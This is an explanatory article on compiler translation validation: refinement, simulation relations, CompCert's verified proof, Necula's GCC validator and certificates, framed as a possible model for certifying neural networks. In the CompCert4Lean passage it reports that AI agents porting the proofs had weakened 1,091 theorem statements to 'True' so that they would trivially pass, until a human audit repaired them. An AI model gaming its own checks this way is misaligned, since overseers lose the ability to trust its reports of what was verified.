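# Compiler translation validation as a model for certifying the behaviour of learned models

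## What a compiler promises and how the promise can be checked

A compiler translates programs from languages that people can read, such as C, into machine code, the only form a processor can execute. Machine code is a long sequence of very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, copying a value from memory or jumping to another place in the sequence. Almost everybody who runs software relies on this translation being faithful. In translation validation, a separate tool checks each compilation by trying to prove that the machine code still does what the original program did. A successful proof gives a guarantee about the machine code without anyone having to read it. A neural network, the kind of learned system behind present-day AI, is also a program that people can hardly read, so it is natural to ask whether the method could carry over.

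### From a loop to a constant

The program before a translation is the source, and the program after it is the target. Qiu (2024), in *Compiler Correctness*, uses a small C function as an example of a source:

```c
int sum10() {
    int res = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= 10; i++) { res += i; }
    return res;
}
```

The function sets `res` to 0, adds the numbers from 1 to 10 to it and returns the total. A literal translation would run the loop ten times, with an addition, a comparison and a jump each time. An optimizing compiler may instead produce the target `return 55`.

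Compilers reach such results in stages. They translate C into machine code through one or more intermediate representations, which are languages for the compiler's own use, simpler than C and less tied to a particular processor than machine code. Each stage, called a pass, rewrites the program in a limited way, either within one representation or from one to the next. An optimization is a rewrite meant to make the target faster or smaller. For the loop above, one pass could write out the ten rounds in full. The next could compute the running totals in advance (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on up to 55), since every number in them is known before the program runs, and a last one could delete the variables that are no longer used. Each of these rewrites is modest, but together they produce a program that does not visibly resemble the source.

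CompCert, a C compiler intended for life-critical software, runs 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early pass that replaces C's several kinds of loop with endless loops that have exits, and a much later one that assigns the program's variables to the processor's small set of registers. Compilers differ in how aggressively they optimize. Godbolt's *When compilers surprise you* (2025) compares what two widely used compilers, GCC and Clang, do with a function that adds up the whole numbers below a given value v. GCC kept a loop but added the numbers two at a time. Clang replaced the loop with a few instructions equivalent to v(v − 1)/2, which gives 55 for v = 11.

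### Observable behaviour

The literal loop and the constant 55 differ in their instructions, running time and register values. A standard of correctness has to ignore these differences and consider only what compiler researchers call observable behaviour, the part of a program's execution that a translation must preserve. For C, this covers whether the program terminates or runs forever, whether it ends normally or with an error, and the sequence of its exchanges with the outside world. Those exchanges include input and output, system calls (requests to the operating system) and accesses to variables that the programmer has marked as volatile, often because they represent a hardware device. For a single function such as `sum10`, the returned value counts as the output.

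The CompCert manual describes observable behaviour as everything the user or the physical world can see of the program's actions, except execution time and memory consumption. These exclusions matter because a proof of correct translation does not cover anything outside the definition.

### Refinement, and why equality is too strict

In Leroy's view, a requirement that source and target have exactly the same observable behaviours is too strong to be usable, partly because a source program may have several permitted behaviours. C does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the two halves of a sum. In an example from Leroy's *Proving the correctness of a compiler* (2019), a shared variable starts at 0, f adds 1 to it and returns the new value, and g subtracts 1 and returns the new value. The expression f() + g() is 1 if f runs first and −1 if g runs first. The compiler picks one order,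 so a correct target can have one behaviour where the source had two.

Undefined behaviour is the other obstacle to equality. It is a source operation that the language gives no meaning, so the compiler may do anything from there on. Examples in C include dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, and signed overflow, which occurs when arithmetic on signed integers (those that can be negative) exceeds the largest value the type can hold. For an ordinary int, that value is 2,147,483,647 on most machines.

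The LLVM Project's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011) explains that a compiler may replace the comparison `x + 1 > x` with "true" because signed integer overflow is undefined in C. The comparison is true for every x below the largest value. At the largest value the source has no defined meaning, so any answer from the target is correct. On a typical processor the addition would wrap round to −2,147,483,648 and make the comparison false. The optimized and unoptimized programs can therefore give different answers for that x, and both are correct translations. GCC and Clang accept an option, `-fwrapv`, that defines overflow as wrapping round. With this option on, the source comparison is false at the largest x, so replacing it with "true" is a compiler bug.

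C's designers accepted this for the sake of speed. A compiler may assume that a loop counting i up from 0 while `i <= N` ends after N + 1 rounds. If overflow wrapped round, the loop would never end when N is the largest integer, and having to allow for that case rules out many loop optimizations. The C23 standard's list of undefined behaviours has 221 entries. Uecker (2026) reports in *Ghosts and Demons*, a review of their status in August 2026, that the standards committee had voted to remove the undefined behaviour for 45 items, not including signed overflow, from the next version of C.

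The standard that fits both obstacles is refinement: every behaviour of the target is one that the source allows. Write S ⇓ B for "program S can run with observable behaviour B", and call S safe if none of its possible behaviours involves an undefined operation. Leroy states the requirement for a source S and a target T as follows:

S safe ⟹ for every B, (T ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

The inner implication runs only from target to source, so a translation may make a program more defined but not less. Lopes and Regehr illustrate this in *Alive2 Part 1* with a source function that divides x by y and a target that does the same except when y is 0, where it returns 8888. The target refines the source because the source has no defined result at y = 0 and the target may supply one. If the two functions are swapped, refinement fails because the new source returns 8888 at y = 0 and the new target has no defined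 result there.

Refinement is weaker than equality, but it is strong enough for what people want from a compiler. If all behaviours of a safe source meet a specification, then all behaviours of the target meet it too, because they are among the source's behaviours. If each pass produces a refinement of its input, the last program also refines the first, so a proof can deal with one pass at a time. However, the guarantee is relative to the source. A mistake in the source carries over to the target, and if an input leads the source into undefined behaviour, refinement does not constrain the target from that point on.

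### Three grounds for trust

People can come to trust a compiled program by testing the compiler, by proving the compiler correct once, or by checking each output.

Testing finds many compiler bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid input and silently produced wrong code for another. Testing still finds many bugs in major compilers. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 in GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, from a 72-hour campaign. Those were crashes, failed internal checks and similar faults in the compiler itself, which are visible when they occur. Silent wrong code is worse because nothing alerts the user to it, and no number of passed tests rules it out for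 the next program.

A verified compiler comes with a single proof that it translates every program correctly. That is, for all S and T, if the compiler turns S into T without reporting an error, then T refines S. (A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this, as Leroy points out, so the proof doesn't show that the compiler is useful.) Such proofs are too long to check by hand, so people write them in a proof assistant, software in which a small trusted kernel checks every step. CompCert's proof is written in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly named Coq. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith, and in early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

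A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but people have to check that the theorem says what was intended. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directing AI agents moved the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to another proof assistant, Lean, in about six weeks. The first audit of the translated definitions found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to the proposition "True", and Lean would have accepted proofs of all of them. The team repaired the statements before the main proof effort began, and the finished port proves all 4,908 of its recorded obligations.

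Translation validation checks the result of each compilation against its source instead of proving the compiler correct. Many validators rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, bit-vectors or arrays can be satisfied. Given x + 2y = 10 and x + y = 7, it returns x = 4 and y = 3. To compare two programs, a validator encodes both as formulas and adds the condition that they receive the same input and return different results. If the solver finds that no values satisfy all the formulas together, the programs agree on every input.

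Qiu gives an example in which the source and target programs return different results. The source computes a = x · y, sets x to 1 if j equals 1, and then returns x · y. A faulty optimization avoids the second multiplication by returning a, even though x may have changed. A solver can find the counterexample x = 2, y = 1, j = 1, for which the source returns 1 and the target returns 2. Such a check can catch bugs that tests miss. Lopes and Regehr ran their validator, Alive2, on the optimizations exercised by LLVM's own test suite and found 27 bugs, even though the suite's tests were passing. Many of the tests had checked only for an expected feature of the target, such as a particular instruction.

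No validator can settle every case, because whether one program refines another is undecidable in general. A validator will sometimes raise a false alarm by failing to confirm a correct translation. It is also a program itself and may contain errors. Leroy's remedy for such errors is to prove the validator correct and discard any output it does not confirm, so that an unproved compiler combined with the validator offers as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler.

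*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that relies on all three grounds. An AI coding agent wrote the compiler's code and proofs in 34 days. Axon's basic translation is proved correct for all programs. Each optimization must instead supply a certificate, which a checker uses to confirm the result. The attempt to prove the basic translation correct exposed a rare case in which copying a floating-point variable produced no code. The certificate checker rejected an optimization that treated a variable as constant throughout a loop when the loop assigned it several different constants. Testing revealed that Axon was storing values in a register that macOS reserves. A proof could easily have missed this bug, because the formal model behind it described the processor but not the operating system's conventions.

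### Neural networks and the question they raise

A neural network is a program as well, but nobody writes its instructions one by one. It is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a table of fixed numbers, adds a further list of fixed numbers, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. Often the simple function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, layer k computes

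hₖ = σ(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

where h₀ is the input, σ is the simple function, and Wₖ and bₖ hold the fixed numbers, known together as weights. The vector hₖ is the layer's activation for that input, and the activation of the last layer is the network's output. In a language model the output is a score for each possible next piece of text. Such models also have components that combine information from different positions in the text, and their weights run into the billions.

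Training sets the network's weights, usually starting from random values. A training program runs the network on examples, computes a single number, the loss, that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this until the network performs well on the examples. This procedure doesn't produce an explanation of how the network arrives at its outputs. Good performance on the examples, like a compiler's passed tests, is evidence of correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it on untried inputs.

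A very small network shows what more one might hope for. Its first layer turns an input (x, y) into the two numbers x − y and y − x, and replaces whichever is negative with zero. Its second layer adds the two. For the input (7, 3), the first activation is (4, 0) and the output is 4. We can compare this network with the readable rule "subtract the smaller number from the larger". If x is larger, the first activation is (x − y, 0); otherwise it is (0, y − x). In either case, the sum matches the rule's result. This argument covers every possible input by relating the network's internal values to the steps of the rule.

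People trust machine code because of its relation to a source program that somebody wrote and can understand. To certify a large trained network in the same way, people would have to relate it, step by step, to something they already understand, closely enough to guarantee how it behaves. It is not clear whether they could. Training does not begin from a source program, so it is not even clear what the network should be compared with.

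## Simulation relations and why they prove correctness

Refinement is a statement about whole executions. A program usually has too many executions to compare one at a time, and some may never end, so a simulation proof compares single steps. It uses a relation between source states and target states that holds when both programs start and that every step preserves.

### States, steps and the relation between them

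A state of a running program consists of the point it has reached, the values of its variables or registers, and the contents of its memory. The formal semantics of a language defines mathematically what its programs do, by specifying the states in which a program can start, the states in which it ends and with what result, and the steps that lead from one state to another. The notation s –e→ s′ means a step from state s to state s′ that produces the observable event e, such as printing a number. Most steps are silent, meaning they change the state without producing an event.

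*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) defines the observable behaviour of a run as its sequence of events, together with its result if the run ends. A run goes wrong if it reaches a non-final state with no next step, which is how semantics of this kind represent undefined behaviour.

Now take a relation between source states s and target states t, and write s ~ t when it holds. For a source that cannot go wrong, it is a simulation relation if it meets four conditions:

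- Start: for every initial target state t there is an initial source state s with s ~ t.
- Step: if s ~ t and t –e→ t′, there is a source state s′ with s –e→ s′ and s′ ~ t′.
- End: if s ~ t and t is final with result r, then s is final with result r.
- Progress: if s ~ t and t is not final, then t has a next step.

Suppose a pass does nothing to the function `sum10` except place `i` in register r1 and `res` in register r2. Let s ~ t hold when both programs have reached the same instruction, with `i` = r1 and `res` = r2. The target adds r1 to r2 where the source adds `i` to `res`. If the equalities hold before that step, they hold after it, whatever the values are. One such check per instruction covers every iteration of the loop.

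The four conditions imply refinement. Let the target run through states t₀, t₁, …, tₙ with events e₁, …, eₙ, some of which may be silent. The start condition provides a source state s₀ with s₀ ~ t₀. Whenever the source has reached a state sₖ with sₖ ~ tₖ, the step condition provides a next state sₖ₊₁ with the same event and sₖ₊₁ ~ tₖ₊₁. By induction, the source can run through s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and produce exactly the target's events. If tₙ is final, so is sₙ, with the same result. If the target runs forever, the same construction gives an infinite source run with the same events. The target cannot go wrong, because the progress condition gives it a next step in every state that is not final. Every behaviour of the target is therefore a behaviour of the source.

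### Forward and backward simulation

The definition above is a backward simulation, because it starts from a step of the target and requires a matching step of the source. A forward simulation starts from a step of the source and requires a matching step of the target. The same induction then leads to the converse conclusion, that every behaviour of a safe source is a behaviour of the target:

S ⇓ B ⟹ T ⇓ B

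Leroy considers forward simulation much easier to prove, since the proof can use induction on the source execution. For example, a compiler might turn the assignment `x = a * b + c` into a multiplication followed by an addition. In a forward proof, one takes the source step, looks up the instructions that the compiler generates for it, and runs both of them. A backward proof has to account for the state after the multiplication alone, when a register holds a · b but x still has its old value, which falls between two source states. The relation has to cover every such intermediate state and identify which source step the target has begun.

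Forward simulation alone does not establish refinement. If the source always prints 1 and the target prints either 1 or 2, the target has every behaviour of the source but also one that the source lacks. Forward simulation does establish refinement if the target is deterministic, meaning that it has only one possible behaviour. A safe source S has at least one behaviour B. By forward simulation the target also has B, and since the target has no other behaviour, all of its behaviours are behaviours of S.

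Real machine code is not fully deterministic in this sense, because its behaviour depends on what it reads from the outside world. CompCert's *Module Smallstep*, the file with the compiler's machine-checked definitions of simulation, therefore uses two conditions that allow for such input. The target must be determinate, meaning that two steps from the same state may differ only in what the outside world supplied, and the same event must lead to the same next state. The source must be receptive, meaning that if it can take a step in which it reads a 7, it can also take one in which it reads any other value the outside world might have supplied. Under these conditions, a forward simulation yields a backward one. *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* (2026) proves a counterpart of this theorem that relates whole behaviours without going through single steps.

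Converting a forward simulation into a backward one is not always possible. When a pass fixes the order in which a program evaluates f() + g(), the target no longer has all the behaviours of the source, so no forward simulation exists and the pass needs a backward proof. Multithreaded programs are harder still, because the processor can interleave the threads' steps in many ways, so the target is not determinate. This is a main reason CompCert does not support such programs.

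### Steps that one program takes alone

So far every step on one side has had exactly one counterpart on the other, which is too rigid for most passes. A pass that removes redundant computations leaves some source steps without a counterpart. Register allocation, which assigns variables to registers, can add target steps that have no counterpart in the source. When the registers run out, the compiler keeps some values in memory, in spill slots, and adds instructions to store and reload them. The definition therefore has to let one program take silent steps while the other stays where it is, which researchers call stuttering.

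Suppose we relax the step condition so that the source may match a target step with any number of steps, including none. Let the source be `return 0` and the target an endless empty loop, and relate the source's initial state to every state of the loop. The start condition holds. Each target step is silent, and the source matches it with no steps, so the states stay related. The end condition holds because the target has no final state, and the progress condition holds because the target always has a next step. All the conditions are met, but the source terminates and the target never does. By the same argument, an endless silent loop would count as a correct translation of any program.

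The usual remedy is a measure, a natural number attached to each pair of related states. It must decrease whenever the target moves and the source stays put, and it may take any new value when the source moves. Natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so the source must move infinitely often in an endless target run, and the endless loop now fails the test. Proofs can also use other ordered sets, as long as they are well-founded, meaning they contain no endless descending sequence.

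*Stuttering for Free* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the measure works. The source prints 42 repeatedly. The target does too, but before each print it executes an instruction that does nothing. The measure is 1 before this idle instruction and 0 after it. Then both programs print, and the measure returns to 1. If we replace the idle instruction with an endless loop, the target never prints, and no starting value is large enough for the proof to succeed.

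In a forward simulation the danger is reversed: the source might run silently forever while the target has stopped. The measure |s| then belongs to the source states. Leroy requires that if s ~ t and s –e→ s′, there is a target state t′ with s′ ~ t′ such that one of the following holds:

- the target gets from t to t′ in one or more steps, producing the event e
- the target gets from t to t′ in zero or more steps, producing the event e, and |s′| < |s|.

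A pass that only adds instructions never needs the measure, since the target takes at least one step for every source step. For a pass that deletes instructions from straight-line code, the measure can be the number of deleted instructions the source has yet to execute.

Measures can be awkward to choose because the prover has to know in advance how long one side may run alone. Cho and colleagues consider a source that prints the nth Fibonacci number as a single mathematical value and a target that computes it with a recursive function. A sufficient measure has to follow the recursion:

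I(n) = 2 + I(n − 1) + I(n − 2) for n ≥ 2, and I(n) = 2 otherwise

This gives 6 for n = 2 and 10 for n = 3, and finding the formula takes some understanding of the program. Their alternative needs no count. Each program must take at least one step before the proof returns to a pair of states it has assumed to be related, but the two programs need not step together. Cho and colleagues prove that this method can establish exactly the same refinements as the older ones, so its advantage is convenience.

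### From one pass to the whole compiler

A compiler proof has to connect the first program to the last through many intermediate programs. Suppose two successive passes turn program P into Q and Q into R, and each pass has a simulation relation. We can combine the two relations by relating a state p of P to a state r of R whenever some state q of Q satisfies p ~ q and q ~ r. When P takes a step, Q matches it with some number of steps, and R matches each of those. The combined relation therefore holds again afterwards, and P and R have produced the same events.

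Combining the measures takes more care. Let a be the measure for the pass from P to Q, and b the measure for the pass from Q to R. When R takes no step, there are two cases. If Q took no step either, a has decreased and b is unchanged. If Q did take a step, b has decreased but a may have changed to any value. CompCert handles both cases by treating the measures as a pair (b, a), comparing b first and a only when the b values are equal. In this order (3, 0) is greater than (2, 50), which is greater than (2, 49). The pair decreases every time R takes no step. It cannot decrease forever, because b can decrease only finitely many times, and a can decrease only finitely many times while b is unchanged.

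Repeating this construction joins any number of passes. It is convenient to join the forward simulations first and convert the result to a backward simulation once, at the end, because then only the final language has to be determinate. This is easy to show for single-threaded machine code. *HELIX* (2026), which presents a verified compiler for control systems, describes combining a simulation for each pass with a single general argument as a standard method that CompCert popularized.

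### A loop before and after optimization

A translation validator can use the same idea for a single compilation. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, built a validator for GCC and explained it with a loop that fills an array of bytes, a. For each i from 0 to n − 1, the loop stores the value g · i + 3 at position i, where g is a global variable. In a simplified notation, with labels for the points in the program, the source is:

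```
b0:  i = 0
b1:  if i < n go to b3, else go to b2
b2:  return i
b3:  a[i] = g * i + 3
     i = i + 1
     go to b1
```

After several optimizations, the target is:

```
b4:  r0 = 0
     if m > 0 go to b6, else go to b5
b5:  return r0
b6:  k = g
     r2 = 3
b7:  a[r0] = r2
     r0 = r0 + 1
     r2 = r2 + k
     if r0 < m go to b7, else go to b5
```

In the target, r0 and r2 are registers, and m and k are spill slots in memory, with m holding n. The compiler has moved the loop's test to the end of each round. The target reads g once, before the loop, and keeps the value in k. The compiler has also applied strength reduction, which replaces a slow operation with a faster one. The source multiplies g by i in every round, whereas the target adds k to the previous value. For g = 5 and n = 3, both programs store 3, 8 and 13.

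Necula's simulation relation for the two programs is a table with five rows. Each row pairs a source point with a target point and lists equalities between their variables:

| Row | Source point | Target point | Equalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b0 | b4 | n = m |
| 2 | b1 | b4 | i = 0, n = m |
| 3 | b2 | b5 | i = r0 |
| 4 | b3 | b6 | i = r0, n = m |
| 5 | b3 | b7 | i = r0, n = m, g = k, g · i + 3 = r2 |

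Every row also requires the two programs' memories to agree, except in the spill slots. A row is correct if the two programs behave equivalently whenever they continue from its points in states that satisfy its equalities. For Necula, equivalent behaviour means making the same function calls and returns, with the same values and memory contents.

To check a row, the validator assumes its equalities and runs both programs forward, using symbols in place of the unknown values. It stops when both programs return or when they reach the points of another row, whose equalities it must then prove. From row 1, the source sets i to 0 and arrives at b1 while the target stays at b4. These are the points of row 2, and its equalities hold. From row 2, the source tests 0 < n and the target tests m > 0. Since n = m, both enter the loop (row 4) or both leave it (row 3). From row 3, they return i and r0,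 which are equal.

Row 4 is too weak as Necula printed it. From there the target sets k to g and r2 to 3 and moves to b7, while the source stays at b3. Row 5 then requires g · i + 3 = 3, which does not follow from i = r0. With g = 5 and i = r0 = 1, the source would store 8 and the target 3. Row 4 also needs i = 0, which row 2 can supply, and with that addition the check succeeds. The optimization itself is correct, but a strict checker would have rejected the printed table.

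Row 5 describes the loop. Suppose its equalities hold and both programs then complete one round, after which the variables have the values i′, r0′ and so on. The source stores g · i + 3 at position i, and the target stores r2 at position r0. By assumption the positions and the values are equal, so the memories still agree.

Next, both programs must run another round or both must stop. The source tests i′ < n and the target tests r0′ < m, that is, i + 1 < n and r0 + 1 < m. These tests have the same outcome because i = r0 and n = m. If both tests are false, the programs arrive at row 3 with i′ = r0′. If both are true, the programs return to row 5, whose equalities must all hold again.

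The last of these equalities is the hardest to establish. The validator has to show that g′ · i′ + 3 = r2′. Substituting what each program did to i and r2 turns this into

g′ · (i + 1) + 3 = r2 + k

and multiplying out the bracket gives

g′ · i + g′ + 3 = r2 + k

If the round does not change g, then g′ = g and the left side is (g · i + 3) + g. By the assumptions g · i + 3 = r2 and g = k, this equals r2 + k, which completes the check. For g = 5 and i = 1, r2 is 8 before the round and 13 after it, which matches 5 · 2 + 3 = 13. The algebra also holds when machine integers wrap around, because wrapping arithmetic obeys the distributive law.

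The step from g′ to g depends on an assumption about memory. During the round, the source wrote to position i of the array a, and that write would have changed g if the two shared an address. GCC assumes they do not overlap because a and g are separate global variables, and Necula's validator makes the same assumption. Necula points out that it could be wrong, since the program never checks i against the size of the array. Suppose the array has 10 bytes, g is stored directly after it and n is 12. The source overwrites g when i is 10 and uses the new value in the next round, while the target continues with the old value in k. The validator can rely on the assumption only because that write is undefined behaviour in C, so the translation still counts as correct.

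Together, the checks cover every value of n and g. Row 5 is a loop invariant, a condition that holds each time the programs reach the same point in the loop, and the proof is by induction on the rounds. Stuttering also occurs, since the source moves alone from row 1 and the target moves alone from row 4. Neither row is on a loop, so each of these moves happens at most once and the proof needs no measure.

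### What the method needs

Any such proof requires a formal semantics for both programs, pairs of points at which to compare them, and an invariant for each pair.

The whole proof depends on the two semantics, which define what a step is. If a semantics omits something, the proof does not cover it, as with the register reserved by macOS in the Axon compiler. A proof in several passes also needs a semantics for every intermediate language. Many validators hard-code the semantics of one particular language. *Translation Validation for Compilation Verification* (Kasampalis, 2021) presents Keq, a checker that takes the semantics of both languages as separate inputs, which makes it easier for people to read and test them.

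The matching points need not include every state. Kasampalis gives an example in which the source program sets x to 0 and then either sets y to 1 or sets x to 1, with the choice left open. The target program makes the choice first and sets x to 0 only on the branch that also sets y to 1. Both programs finish with x = 0 and y = 1, or with x = 1. However, the source has an intermediate state in which x is already 0 and both branches are still possible, and no state in the target matches it. A proof that compares the programs only at the beginning and the end doesn't need to match this state.

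Kasampalis requires enough points that every final state is one of them and every endless run passes through them infinitely often. In practice this means placing a point in each loop, as row 5 does. Otherwise one program could run forever between two points while the other terminates. Related states must also agree on relevant properties, such as the values of corresponding variables. Without that requirement, one could relate the initial states and the final states of any two terminating programs and declare them equivalent.

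Finding the invariants is usually the hardest part. Checking Necula's table takes little more than substitution and school algebra, but something must first produce the equality g · i + 3 = r2. The compiler could supply it, since it performed the strength reduction. Necula preferred to leave GCC unchanged, so his validator infers the table from the two programs. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) notes that this works only if every branch in the target corresponds to one in the source and equalities are enough to relate the variables.

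The small network that computes the difference between two numbers has a proof of the same form. Its semantics is the formula for a layer, and the matching point lies between the two layers. The invariant is the formula for the first activation in each of the two cases. This invariant was easy to find because the network has only two layers and the rule to compare the network with was already available.

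## Proving the compiler or checking its output

Verified compilers and translation validation differ in how much work the proofs take, what happens when the compiler makes a mistake, and what users still have to trust. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, uses both approaches.

### CompCert's proof

Write Comp(S) = T if the compiler turns S into T without reporting an error. In 2009 Leroy stated CompCert's theorem as follows, for every source S, target T and behaviour B:

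Comp(S) = T and S ⇓ B and B does not go wrong ⟹ T ⇓ B

This is the conclusion that a forward simulation provides. Leroy assumed a deterministic target, so the theorem also establishes refinement.

The 2009 version translated a large subset of C into assembly language, a readable form of machine code, for the PowerPC processor. It had 14 passes, some of which stay within one language. The main steps were:

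| From | To | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clight (simplified C) | C#minor | Operations no longer depend on the types of their operands |
| C#minor | Cminor | Some local variables move to memory, the rest become candidates for registers |
| Cminor | CminorSel | Expressions use the processor's combined instructions |
| CminorSel | RTL | The program becomes a graph of simple instructions |
| RTL | LTL | Variables receive registers or places in memory |
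| LTL | LTLin | The graph becomes a list with jumps |
| LTLin | Linear | Instructions to store and reload spilled variables appear |
| Linear | Mach | Each function's block of memory receives its layout |
| Mach | PowerPC assembly | Abstract instructions become real ones |

Many of these languages differ only slightly, but Leroy kept them separate because that made the proofs more convenient. He also found that many passes compiler textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly hard to prove correct.

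The development took 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines and the semantics of the languages 10%. The remaining 76% was proof, or more than five lines of proof for every line of algorithm. By 2018 it had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

CompCert produced reasonably fast programs. On a small set of benchmarks in 2009, they ran on average 12% slower than those GCC produced at its second optimization level. However, anyone who adds an optimization to CompCert must also supply a proof, and sometimes has to change the underlying semantics. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) gives this as the reason CompCert still lacks some optimizations that many other compilers have.

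### Where random testing found bugs

Csmith, the random program generator, provides an independent test of what the proof achieved. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong, since the developers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same incorrect output.

Of the more than 325 bugs they reported, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Two of the GCC bugs and nine of the LLVM bugs produced wrong code even with optimization switched off. Other methods have since found many more bugs. Su, in *EMI Testing*, counts over 1,000 in GCC and LLVM in three years.

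Csmith found bugs in CompCert too, and their locations are informative. One of them affected this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

A C function that returns the result of `-1 <= (1 && x)` should always return 1, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0. An unsigned comparison, which treats −1 as a very large number, would give that result. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, the part of the compiler that reads C, which the proof did not yet cover. Leroy later extended the proof to include the conversions between number types that had caused such errors.

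Two further bugs came from the semantics of PowerPC assembly. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field cannot hold anything below −32,768. The formal semantics omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. The assembler, which turns assembly language into machine code, rejected it.

The team also found bugs in the middle passes, where most optimization happens, in every compiler except CompCert. This is strong evidence for the value of the proof, although CompCert also optimized less than the other compilers and so had fewer places for such bugs.

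### Validating GCC

Necula credits the original work on translation validation to Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, who published it in 1998. They validated the output of a non-optimizing compiler that translated Signal, a language that describes a program as flows of data, into C. Necula wanted to know whether the method would also work for a widely used optimizing compiler not designed for it.

Necula used an existing GCC option that writes out the program after every pass. His validator read these files and compared each version with the next. It had about 10,500 lines of code, roughly the size of a single GCC pass. He ran it while compiling GCC itself (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions).

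For GCC's own code, the validator had to prove about 270 equalities per function in a typical pass. It left 0.1% of them unproved for register allocation and 0.01% for instruction scheduling, compared with 3.2% for loop optimizations and 3.5% for the removal of repeated computations. These failures were partly due to mistakes in matching the two programs' branches, since one wrong match can produce many false equalities, which cannot be proved.

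For some passes, the validator raised a false alarm in about 10% of functions. Necula considered this too many for practical use because a person has to investigate each one. He also ran the validator on an older version of GCC with two known bugs. It detected both, but in one case it also raised three false alarms on a program of only 100 lines.

Validation slowed compilation by a factor of about four. Writing out the intermediate programs and reading them back roughly doubled the time again, but a validator built into the compiler would not have to do this.

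This was a modest effort compared with CompCert's three person-years of proof, and GCC optimized more than CompCert did. But the guarantee was weaker, because it covered only the passes between GCC's parser and its final code generator and depended on Necula's validator, which nobody had proved correct.

### Certificates

Much of Necula's difficulty came from having to guess what GCC had done. Rinard (1999), in *Credible Compilation*, proposed that the compiler should instead supply a certificate with each target, in the form of a proof that a simple checker can confirm. One of Rinard's examples is a program of roughly this form:

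```
x = 1
y = 2
while i < 24:
    i = i + x + y
    g = 2 * i
```

The only observable result is the final value of g. Because x + y is always 3, the compiler replaces the first line of the loop with `i = i + 3`. The certificate for this change contains two kinds of statement. Some describe only the source program, such as that x = 1 and y = 2 whenever execution reaches x + y. Others relate the source program to the optimized one, such as that i and g have the same values in both at the start of each loop iteration.

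The checker confirms these statements by the same induction that a validator uses, but it does not have to find them. At the sum, it may assume that x = 1, that y = 2 and that i is equal in both programs. Then i + x + y equals i + 3, so i is still equal afterwards. If the loop also assigned a new value to y, the statement y = 2 would fail and the checker would reject the certificate.

Many systems produce only partial certificates. In *Lazy Code Transformations in a Formally Verified Compiler*, an unproved routine performs several optimizations, including strength reduction, and passes hints about the invariants to a proved validator. The routine already computes these facts to optimize the program, so providing them takes little extra work.

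Rinard expected certificates to let large groups of people who did not trust each other work on the same compiler. A faulty or even malicious pass can supply any certificate, but if the checker is correct, the worst outcome is a rejected translation.

A certificate can also be about the target program alone. In proof-carrying code, which Leroy compares with the other approaches, the compiler supplies a proof that the target meets a fixed specification, such as never accessing forbidden memory. The checker doesn't need the source program, but the proof covers only that specification, so a target that meets it but computes the wrong answer would pass.

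### Proving only the checker

Suppose someone proves that a validator never accepts a wrong translation:

Validate(S, T) = true ⟹ T refines S

An unproved compiler combined with such a validator is then as trustworthy as a verified one. The proof is worthwhile if the validator is simpler than the compiler, and register allocation is a good example of how large the difference can be. Consider this program:

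```
a = x + 1
b = x * 2
c = a + b
d = c * b
return d
```

A variable is live at a point if the program may still read its current value. After the first line, x and a are live; after the second, a and b; and after the third, b and c. Two variables that are live at the same time need different registers. Two registers are enough here because r1 can hold x, then b, then d, while r2 holds a and then c.

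Finding such an assignment is a graph-colouring problem. Each variable is a node, each register is a colour, and a line joins any two variables that cannot share a register. The problem is NP-hard, and every known method for solving it takes exponential time in the worst case. With 100 variables and 16 registers, there are 16¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Compilers therefore use complicated heuristics that usually find a good one. Checking a proposed assignment is much simpler, because it only requires confirming that each pair of joined variables has different registers. The small program has three such pairs, and 100 variables have at most 4,950.

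CompCert's 2009 version took advantage of this. An unproved routine coloured the graph, and a short proved function checked the result. If the check failed, compilation stopped. The proof of the pass then used a simulation relation in which, at each point,

value of v in the source = value of φ(v) in the target, for every live variable v

where φ(v) is the register or memory location assigned to v. The restriction to live variables is essential. After the third line of the example r2 contains c, and it no longer matches a, which had the same register. This does no harm because the program never reads a again.

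Blazy, Robillard and Appel later proved a colouring algorithm itself correct, which took 4,800 lines, so a bad colouring could no longer stop compilation. Rideau and Leroy, in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, instead proved a validator for the entire pass. The validator also handles variables that move between registers and memory during their lifetime, so unproved code can make all the allocation and spilling decisions.

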